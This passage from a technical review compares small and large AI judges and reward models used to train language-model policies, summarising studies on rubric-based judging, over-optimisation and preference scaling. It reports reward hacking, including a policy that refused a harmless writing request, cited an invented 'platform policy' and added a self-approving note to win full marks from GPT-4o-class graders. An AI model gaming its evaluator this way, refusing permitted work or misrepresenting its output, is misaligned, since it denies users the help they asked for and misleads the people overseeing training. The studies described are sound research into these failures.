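Training adjusts only the classifier's weights $u$ and the constant $b$, not the language model, but the probe still needs labelled examples. The labels here were verdicts by GPT-4o, which was also the reference evaluator throughout the study.

The probabilities go directly into the reward, so scores seldom tie. Xie and colleagues reword undesirable criteria as things to avoid and use the absolute values of their weights. If the probe gives 0.9 for the emergency call, 0.2 for duration and 0.95 for avoiding a drug dose, the reward is (5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.95)/10, or 0.775. Yes-or-no verdicts would give 0.8.

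The table shows how well each method reproduced GPT-4o's verdicts on fixed answers. Each general question has four answers and six criteria, two mandatory with a weight of 3 and four others with a weight of 1, and the score is the weighted share of matching verdicts. Each science question has two answers and 6 to 11 criteria, and the score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for met criteria and the F1 for unmet criteria.

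| Judge | General, generated | General, Yes/No | General, probe | Science, generated | Science, Yes/No | Science, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

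Model size matters a great deal for generated verdicts and much less for probes. On the science questions, the smallest probe outperforms the largest model's generated verdicts by 18 points. On the general questions, generated verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter model do about as well as the 1.7-billion-parameter probe.

Part of the probe's advantage comes from its training. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts, the score for its generated verdicts rose from 0.518 to 0.902 on the general questions, better than its probe. On the science questions it rose from 0.443 to 0.708, still well below the probe. The same training lowered the score for the largest model's generated verdicts on the general questions to 0.846.

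When the generated verdicts of the 1.7-billion-parameter model were wrong, they were usually too lenient. On the science answers, 33.7% of its decisions were wrong acceptances and 4.2% were wrong rejections, compared with 6.7% and 9.0% for the probe. In one example, the question asks for the main process that releases energy in stars, and the answer names the fusion of hydrogen into helium. One criterion also requires an explanation that fusion converts mass into energy, which the answer lacks. The generated verdict accepted the answer, and the probe rejected it.

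Labels for a few hundred answers are enough to train a useful probe. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe reached 0.767 with 50 science questions, 0.805 with 100 and 0.834 with 1,000. But it was less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. When the researchers added answers by two models from other families, Mistral and OLMo, its score fell from 0.835 to 0.741, though generated verdicts scored only 0.394. In a separate comparison, a probe trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical criteria, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical criteria. This matters for reinforcement learning because the policy's answers change as it learns.

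### Policies trained with small judges

Xie and colleagues then used the judges as rewards to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science prompts. They ran GRPO for 800 steps with four sampled answers per prompt, changing only the judge between runs. GPT-4o scored the final policies on 100 held-out prompts. The table also gives each judge's macro-F1 on fixed science answers, although they refitted the 1.7-billion-parameter probe on 500 labelled answers for this experiment.

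| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6 billion, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7 billion, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4 billion, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8 billion, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8 billion, generated verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

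Training against any of the judges produced a much better policy than no training. But the 8-billion-parameter probe, which did best on fixed answers, produced the worst trained policy, and the judge that did worst on fixed answers produced the second best.

To find out why, Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of rollouts per judge from the end of training. The 8-billion-parameter probe gave every answer a reward above 0.95, and the average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005. The average reward was 0.911 and the standard deviation 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, compared with 0.706 and 0.102 for the generated verdicts. The researchers suggest that the largest probe's rewards were too similar to rank the answers.

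The effect may be worse than having no signal, because GRPO scales up small differences in reward, as it does with HERO's rewards for rejected answers. The policy may therefore follow tiny differences in the probe's score that probably have little to do with quality. One of this policy's answers contained several copies of the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o scored the answer 0.

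The same may have been happening with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. Its rewards averaged 0.911 on training rollouts, while GPT-4o scored the policy at 0.643 on the test prompts. Some of this gap may come from the difference in prompts, but the gap was smaller for the generated verdicts, at 0.706 against 0.594. A longer run might therefore have changed the ranking.

The main comparison, 0.643 for a 1.7-billion-parameter probe against 0.594 for an 8-billion-parameter generative judge, doesn't isolate the effect of size. The two judges also differ in how they produce verdicts, and only the probe had learned from GPT-4o's labels on the same kind of question. Because GPT-4o also graded the policies, the probe had in effect learned the grader's standards. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge or with generated verdicts from the small one, so the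 experiment can't separate these three explanations. The four probes differ only in size, and the policies trained with them show no steady trend with it.

A difference of 0.049 is also within the margin of error, and the two intervals overlap. The intervals cover only the variation from the choice of 100 test prompts. They exclude variation between training runs because the researchers ran each setting once.

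Two independent checks indicate that training with the small probe improved the policy. Members of the research team, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred the trained policy's answer on 72 of 100 prompts and the untrained model's on 6. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, which was graded without the probe, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Neither check compared the policy with the one trained by the 8-billion-parameter judge. So "match" in this study means that the reference evaluator rated the policy trained with the small judge about as highly as the one trained with a judge five times its size. The small judge had been trained on the reference evaluator's verdicts, and the larger one had not. Both judges are small by the standards of other work, and the study does not show how far either falls short of training directly with GPT-4o.

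### Fifty-two candidate judges

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* tests a much wider range of judges, all without further training. The researchers screened 52 models by comparing their verdicts on an 8-billion-parameter policy's answers to the hard part of HealthBench with reference verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement ranged from 50.9% to 95.5%. The highest was for Claude Opus 4.6 itself, which graded three criteria at a time with little reasoning in the screen, but one at a time with more reasoning for the reference verdicts.

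The screen used only about 110 criteria, judging from one model that returned a verdict on a single criterion and none on the other 99.1%. Each verdict is therefore worth about 0.9 percentage points. Many of the candidates scored between 78% and 87%, close enough that a different set of answers could easily reorder them.

The researchers chose twelve of these judges for training, including both small models and strong, expensive ones. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3,600 health conversations. They also trained the largest policy on a few hundred finance and legal tasks from PRBench, a set of professional questions with expert-written rubrics. Three reference evaluators, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, graded the finished policies one criterion at a time, and the researchers averaged their scores.

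The reference evaluators agreed with one another on 84.4% to 90.8% of criteria. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the inexpensive judges, agreed with them on about 85%, roughly as often as some of the references agreed with each other. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no mistakes.

The table gives results for eight of the judges on the hard HealthBench questions. The F1 column measures agreement with the reference evaluators on fixed answers, and the other columns give the scores of the trained policies.

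| Judge | F1 | 8-billion policy | 4-billion policy | 1.7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 flash preview | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
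| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B have the same F1 as judges, but training with Gemma 4 26B doubled the largest policy's score, while training with Qwen3 8B halved it. Their published precision, recall and accuracy imply Youden indexes of roughly 0.58 and 0.55, so if their errors were random, the two judges would have trained policies at almost the same speed. Qwen3 8B must have made systematic errors that don't show up in an average over fixed answers.

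Self-preference can't be the whole explanation for the collapse. The judge may have favoured the 8-billion-parameter policy's writing, because that policy started as the same model, but the other two policies also ended below their starting scores under this judge. In the screen, Qwen3 8B failed to return a verdict on 8.2% of criteria, whereas most of the other chosen judges always returned one. The paper does not establish what caused the collapse.

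LFM2 24B has a Youden index of about 0.08, and its scores had almost no correlation with those of the reference evaluators, so it supplied little information. If its errors were random, they would leave a policy roughly where it began. The 8-billion-parameter policy still gained slightly on the hard questions, but the smallest policy's answers shrank from an average of 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

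Agreement helps screen out a judge like LFM2 24B. In a comparison without the Qwen3 8B judge, accuracy on fixed answers accounts for about 65% of the differences in policy scores that the choice of judge explains. In another comparison, which includes the Qwen3 8B judge but only the 8-billion-parameter policy, no measure of agreement accounts for more than about a tenth. Both comparisons describe the same runs and don't predict new ones, but they suggest that a test on fixed answers can miss the most harmful judge.

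An evaluator's parameter count is also a poor guide to how well it trains policies. Qwen3 235B trained weaker policies than Gemma 4 26B at every size. GPT oss 120B beat GPT oss 20B on health questions but did worse on finance, 0.38 against 0.45, even though its F1 there was higher. In that finance run, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 9% to 96%, which may have lowered the score. Parameter counts can also mislead because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The full names of Gemma 4 26B and LFM2 24B end in A4B and A2B, which by convention means that they use only about 4 and 2 billion.

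The paper's case for inexpensive judges rests mainly on Gemma 4 26B. Averaged over the three subject areas, two test sets and three reference evaluators, the policy it trained scored 0.010 (about one point) below the best policy from any judge that finished a run, and captured 95% of the available improvement. The researchers couldn't afford to train a policy with any of the reference evaluators, so it is unknown whether one of those would have done better than all the judges they tested.

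That result also has a selection effect, because the researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing which policies turned out best, and a developer must choose a judge before training. They also compared selection rules that don't use the training results, again on the same data. Choosing the judge with the best combination of F1 and rank correlation gave an average gap of 0.024 and captured 84% of the improvement. Choosing the cheapest judge gave 0.028 and 82%. Measuring agreement therefore helped very little in choosing among these judges, though the candidates had already passed a screen and the cheapest one happened to be adequate.

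These averages apply only to the 8-billion-parameter policy. The smaller policies were more sensitive to the judge. On the mixed test, which includes easier health questions, the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.29. Of the eleven judges that completed a run with it, only Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Gemini 3 flash preview led to a higher score after training. Seven led to a lower score, including GPT oss 20B, whose F1 of 0.81 on that test was the second highest. For a policy this small, training with a judge that seems good enough at grading fixed answers may be worse than no training.

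The researchers repeated some runs but didn't control the random seeds, so they can't tell how much of the difference between two judges is due to chance. Gaps of one or two points between the better judges are too small to rank them. The collapses under Qwen3 8B are much larger and occur in three policies of different sizes.

### Reasoning and distillation

Small judges have a harder job when they must check several criteria at once. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025) trains models to follow instructions with explicit constraints. A program checks length, format and keywords, and a language model checks constraints such as style. The dataset has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, most of which need the language model. The program and the language model each give a mark of 1 if the answer meets every constraint they check and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the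 average of the two marks. An answer that passes the program's checks but has the wrong tone therefore earns 0.5, however many other constraints it meets.

The main judge was QwQ-32B, which writes out long reasoning before its verdict. Peng and colleagues distilled it into a smaller judge by training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to reproduce about 130,000 of its verdicts on answers by six models. They used each judge to train the same policy, the version of Tulu 3 that had been through imitation training only. The table gives percentages on five tests of instruction following. For Multi-IF, which has several turns, it gives the score on the third turn.

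| Judge | IFEval | Multi-IF | SysBench | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 33.2 | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| 7 billion, distilled | 80.0 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| 7 billion, not distilled | 77.1 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, no long reasoning | 76.9 | 48.5 | – | – | 71.0 |

Peng and colleagues call the distilled judge's results comparable to those of QwQ-32B. The two are equal on FollowBench, but on IFEval the distilled judge adds 11.6 points, 72% of the 16.1 that QwQ-32B adds. Although it trails QwQ-32B by up to five points, the distilled judge was clearly better than the same model without distillation on every test except CFBench. The undistilled judge gave higher rewards at the start of training, and they then rose little, as a lenient judge's would.

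The 72-billion-parameter judge did no better than the undistilled 7-billion-parameter one on any of the three tests that include both. Peng and colleagues suggest that checking all the constraints in a single pass requires step-by-step reasoning, which the large judge didn't do. Xie and colleagues' probes needed no written reasoning, but they judged one criterion at a time and had learned from labelled examples. A developer using a small judge without reasoning should probably split the rubric into single questions, although neither study directly compares this with checking all the criteria at once.

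IFEval contains only constraints that a program can check, and a program also scored those constraints in training, so the benchmark measures the judge only indirectly. When QwQ-32B was given those constraints as well, the IFEval score dropped from 84.5 to 81.7, so the program was the better scorer for the constraints it could check. When training used only the program and left the other constraints unchecked, the score was 74.7.

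### How much the criterion tells the judge

*RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge a different kind of policy, a small network that walks through a graph of facts to find support for an answer. The judge scores each finished path 1 if it fully supports the fact in question, 0.5 if it is relevant but falls short, and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared this judge with a rule that rewards paths for ending at the right place in the graph. When the question is who Ramanujan's academic advisor was, the rule rewards a path from Ramanujan to the Hardy–Ramanujan formula to G. H. Hardy, although that path says nothing about advising. The researchers report that even a small judge can match or exceed the rule in the quality of the final answers. However, this flawed rule is a much easier standard to meet than a larger judge would be.

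Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-235B as the judge, and report that replacing the judge with a 32-billion-parameter open model left the policy's quality "essentially unchanged". This is a direct comparison, since the two policies differ only in the judge's size. The smaller judge is still larger than most of the others in this section.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to their criteria, which state the fact that the judge must look for. A judge can easily check whether an answer explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, but must know the science to check whether an answer gives a scientifically accurate explanation. Four other judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 more on specific criteria than on vague ones, which leave the standard to the judge. Average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.72 for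 the specific criteria and 0.61 for the vague ones, but only 59 of the 5,386 criteria were vague.

Writing specific criteria takes a strong model or an expert. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write them before training by comparing answers from stronger models with the policy's own. They did not test whether a 32-billion-parameter model could write the rubric in addition to applying it. A large model may still be necessary, but it runs once per prompt instead of once per rollout.

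Training also used only prompts on which the untrained policy's pass rate was between 20% and 50%, so that a group would usually contain both better and worse answers. Without this filter, the policy scored 69.7 instead of 76.5 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests. In this setup, the choice of prompts mattered more than the size of the judge.

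## Small against large evaluators in judging overall quality

Without an answer key or a rubric, the evaluator must decide which of two whole answers is better. Human preferences are expensive, and measuring small effects takes a lot of them, so many experiments on evaluator size use a large model's preferences instead. The large model labels the answers used to train the smaller evaluators, and it is also the reference evaluator for the policies trained with them.

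### Over-optimisation and the size of the reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference evaluator. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by that model, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one. As training continued, the policy's reference score rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller reward model kept rising. They called the fall in the reference score *over-optimisation*.

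To describe the curve, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and let $R$ be the gain in the reference score. For reinforcement learning they found

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

and for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest,

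$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the reward model's flaws outweigh the gains. The researchers found the formulas by trying different curves on the data, not by deriving them from theory. But after they fitted the second formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, it still predicted the reference score well for values up to 60,000.

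In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every reward model, so size affected only $\beta$. The first formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 10.3$, and the gain there rises from 1.8 to 3.1. A modest improvement in the reward model therefore lets the policy move much further before it starts to get worse.

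With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty didn't help, because it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Quality improved less for a 6-billion-parameter policy than for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting point for both.

These were GPT-3 models, and most of the reward models were tiny by current standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the reference. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The study also found that smaller models erred by relying more on simple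 features, such as the length of the answer. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports the same weakness at larger sizes. Its researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, but answer lengths stayed much more stable with the largest. The largest also gave the best style-adjusted scores on Arena-Hard and around 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two fixed answers, did not always predict which reward model would train the better policy. The researchers suspect that differences above a score of 90 matter less than how easily a policy can exploit the reward model.

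### Preference data as a limit

A large reward model still needs comparisons to learn from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, which trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For all three sizes, the gain in the reference score was roughly proportional to

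$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developer allows. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. If $K$ isn't the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the gain by only 41%. A developer should therefore increase $K$ only in proportion to $\log M$.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper bound of this form that holds however a developer turns the comparisons into a reward. The bound implies that a larger reward model can't exceed the limit set by the comparison data, but the proof assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent random draw, so the evaluator has no information about an answer until it appears in a comparison. A pretrained language model learns a great deal about good writing before it is trained on any preferences, and larger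 ones presumably learn more, which the bound doesn't account for. The experiments also used best-of-$n$ sampling and a direct reweighting of the policy's answers instead of reinforcement learning.

### Judges that compare stories

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the size of the judges from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and that of the policies from 0.6 to 8 billion. Each judge chose the better of two short stories.

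Their reference evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it hadn't seen. They trained the smaller judges on its verdicts for about 21,800 pairs. *Answer-only* judges learned by imitation to output A or B straight away. *Reasoning* judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by GRPO, with a reward for the right verdict.

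The researchers trained the policies with online direct preference optimisation. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, and the judge read them in both orders and voted each time. If the votes didn't cancel out, the update raised the probability of the preferred story relative to the other. Every ten steps, the reference evaluator compared new stories, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

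The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on fixed pairs at every size, but they usually did worse as rewards. The table shows the best rating of the policy trained with the answer-only judge minus that of the policy trained with the reasoning judge.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to +49 |
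| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | +43 to +176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to +104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | +104 to +239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | +49 to +241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to +143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | +128 to +488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | +158 to +573 |

The answer-only judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The intervals account only for the choice of comparisons behind the ratings, not for variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each policy once. Higher accuracy on fixed pairs also did not predict a better reward within a single judge's training. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a better policy after 250 training steps, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than after 300 steps, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

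Larger judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best Elo ratings were 1488, 1549 and 1719 for answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, with a rating of 1507 for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 1451 for the 14-billion-parameter judge. A curve that Raychev and colleagues fitted to all the runs estimates a gain of about 136 Elo points for each doubling in the size of an answer-only judge and 116 for a reasoning judge. The curve has six coefficients for sixteen data points, so it may not predict other runs.

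Larger policies seemed to find the reasoning judge's flaws sooner. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters, because they measured how far a policy had moved, not how many steps it had taken. A larger policy may cover the same distance in fewer steps.

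The ratings are weaker evidence about story quality. In one setting, 94% of the best answer-only policy's stories began with the same line. The researchers also had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the two kinds of policy at their peaks. It chose the answer-only story in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result is a reason to doubt that the lead would hold with a different reference evaluator.

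### Policies that fool the reference evaluator

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on general requests and found the opposite result for reasoning. Their reference evaluator was GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons at length before it grades. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of its scores, each from 0 to 9, and trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

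The judges that gave a score without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Judging by scores from GPT-OSS-120B, the policies exploited all four. Most policies eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their GPT-OSS-120B scores collapsed. Larger judges generally delayed the collapse and led to a higher peak in the GPT-OSS-120B score before it. A Kullback–Leibler penalty didn't prevent the collapse.

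The results for reasoning judges depended on how the researchers trained them. For some of the judges, the table shows agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and the scores that GPT-OSS-120B gave the policies late in training.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' late scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given a rubric | 89.7 | Low |
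| 4 billion, reasoning learned from scores alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3 | High |

The last two judges were first trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. Policies trained with them kept improving, as judged by GPT-OSS-120B, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge eventually declined, though they peaked higher and fell less than those trained with a judge of the same size without reasoning.

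When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the high scores were undeserved. One user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy, a Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, refused on the grounds of "platform policy". It then added a line that appeared to end the response, a note saying that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. GPT-OSS-120B gave this response 9 out of 9. All of the roughly 100 outputs that the researchers inspected followed the same pattern.

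Liu and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions several times to warn against the trick, but it still worked on GPT-OSS-120B. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, beat the baseline model on 89.6% of the creative-writing requests, about the same as DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and more than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%).

The usual check for exploitation is to score the policy with a stronger evaluator, which would have shown steady progress here. This is probably because the small judge learned the reference evaluator's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that exploited a weakness in one also exploited it in the other. If so, the policies exploited the reasoning judges too, and the reference scores don't show which size of judge trained the most useful policy.

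A similar explanation may reconcile the two studies. In each, the judges that trained the higher-scoring policies were of the same kind as the reference evaluator. The reference evaluator for the stories answers without reasoning, while GPT-OSS-120B, the reference evaluator in the other study, reasons. A small judge that resembles the reference evaluator may pass on that evaluator's preferences, good and bad, to the policies it trains. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result but did not test it. Neither study therefore shows whether reasoning makes a judge better at training policies that people would prefer.

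### The case for small evaluators

Tests on fixed answers are more favourable to small models. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) uses evaluators with only 150 or 400 million parameters. They read a whole text at once and fill in a blank, unlike models that write answers one word at a time. The prompt contains the request and both answers, and ends with a sentence stating that the better option is choice "blank", which the model fills with 0 or 1. Pan trained a separate model for each of chat, reasoning (mathematics and code) and safety (refusing harmful requests). The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, where a random choice would score 50%.

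| Evaluator | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One model for all three, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The specialists matched a 70-billion-parameter model, 175 times their size, on reasoning and came close on safety. On chat, the category closest to overall quality, they made about twice as many errors as the larger model. Extra training on conversations raised their chat score to 83.9. Performance also dropped sharply when a single small model had to cover all three areas, as a general assistant's evaluator would.

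The comparison slightly favours the small models, as Pan acknowledges, because they saw both answers side by side, while the official version of the test scores each answer separately. Pan didn't train any policies with the small models, so the results don't show how soon a policy would exploit one.

A theoretical argument for small evaluators is that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, examined a case where this seems doubtful. An *implicit reward model* has no separate output for the score. It scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how much training has raised the answer's probability:

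$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. A higher score means a higher probability of writing the answer, so it might seem that such a model can learn to recognise correct answers only by learning to produce them.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still almost never write a correct answer. Suppose each prompt has a set of correct answers, and call the model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every correct answer scores at least $\delta$ more than every incorrect one. Such a verifier can exist even if its total probability of writing a correct answer is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the original model's. One way to build it is to multiply the original probability of every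 correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and then shrink all the probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. The common factor cancels when a correct answer's score is compared with an incorrect one's, so the scores differ by exactly $\delta$. If $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is 10 and the original model wrote a correct answer once in a million attempts, the new one writes one at most once in 100,000.

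A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on this problem told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, but didn't write a single valid route.

The theorem assumes that every answer is either correct or incorrect, which isn't true of stories or advice. It does not involve model size, and it proves that a suitable set of probabilities exists, but not that training would find it or that a small network could represent it. Checking a Hamiltonian cycle means going through a short list of requirements one at a time, which is closer to grading against stated criteria than to judging overall quality.

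The same paper reports a weakness in implicit reward models. The researchers trained several small models to favour answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. When they reworded the answers without changing the meaning, the implicit reward models picked the right one only about 2% of the time, while ordinary scalar reward models built from the same language models made no errors. A policy's wording changes throughout training, so an evaluator of any size that depends on particular words is a risky reward.

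### Why size seems to matter more without criteria

A developer can avoid some of these problems by turning a judgement of overall quality into a list of questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that generates a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions, adding a small program wherever code can check an item. A language model and the programs grade answers against the checklist, and preference training uses the resulting ranking. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores by a relative 5.4% on FollowBench, 6.9% on InFoBench and 6.4% on Arena-Hard. Other kinds of automatic feedback, including reward models, gave mixed results. FollowBench and InFoBench mostly test whether an answer meets explicit requirements, which is what the checklists train, so the gain on Arena-Hard is better evidence about overall quality. The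 checklist scores matched human preferences only about as well as many fine-tuned reward models did.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, distinguish choosing and weighting the criteria for a judgment from applying them carefully. In mathematics the criterion is obvious, so only applying it is difficult. In open-ended requests, a judge can apply a criterion perfectly and still give the wrong verdict because it chose the wrong criterion.

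Training judges on people's short explanations of their preferences, which name the criterion that decided each case, raised accuracy by 2 to 9 points on subjective categories compared with training on the verdict alone. It made little difference on most objective categories. The judges came in two sizes, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which it uses about 3 billion at a time. On the RewardBench 2 test, the larger judge was 8.4 points more accurate on factuality and 7.9 points more accurate on whether an answer stays on topic, while the two were equal on mathematics. The pattern varied with the training method. When trained on verdicts alone, the larger judge also led by 8.7 points on safety.

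Size probably matters more for judging overall quality than for applying stated criteria because the evaluator also has to choose the criteria. Choosing them takes knowledge of what a good answer to the particular request would contain, and larger models have more of it. A small evaluator without that knowledge would have to rely on features that usually accompany good answers, such as length or a confident tone, and a policy can easily add more of those. A rubric supplies the criteria, which may be why some small judges came close to large ones in the experiments on stated criteria.

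This explanation is untested, and one result counts against it. Liu and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each request, and policies still exploited the judge. However, the judge gave each answer one overall score rather than judging each criterion separately, so it still had to combine the criteria itself. The benefit of size may also partly come from the reference evaluators, which in several of these studies belong to the same family as the judges. A larger judge may simply copy its teacher more closely. A fair test would train the same policy with a small and a large judge, both with and without written criteria, and have people grade the results.

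## Memory, time and money spent on scoring

A larger evaluator needs more compute for each verdict, and a training run can need millions of verdicts. The memory, time and money spent on scoring also depend heavily on how many other models the run keeps in memory, how much text the evaluator generates before its verdict, and how long the rest of each training step takes.

### What has to fit in memory

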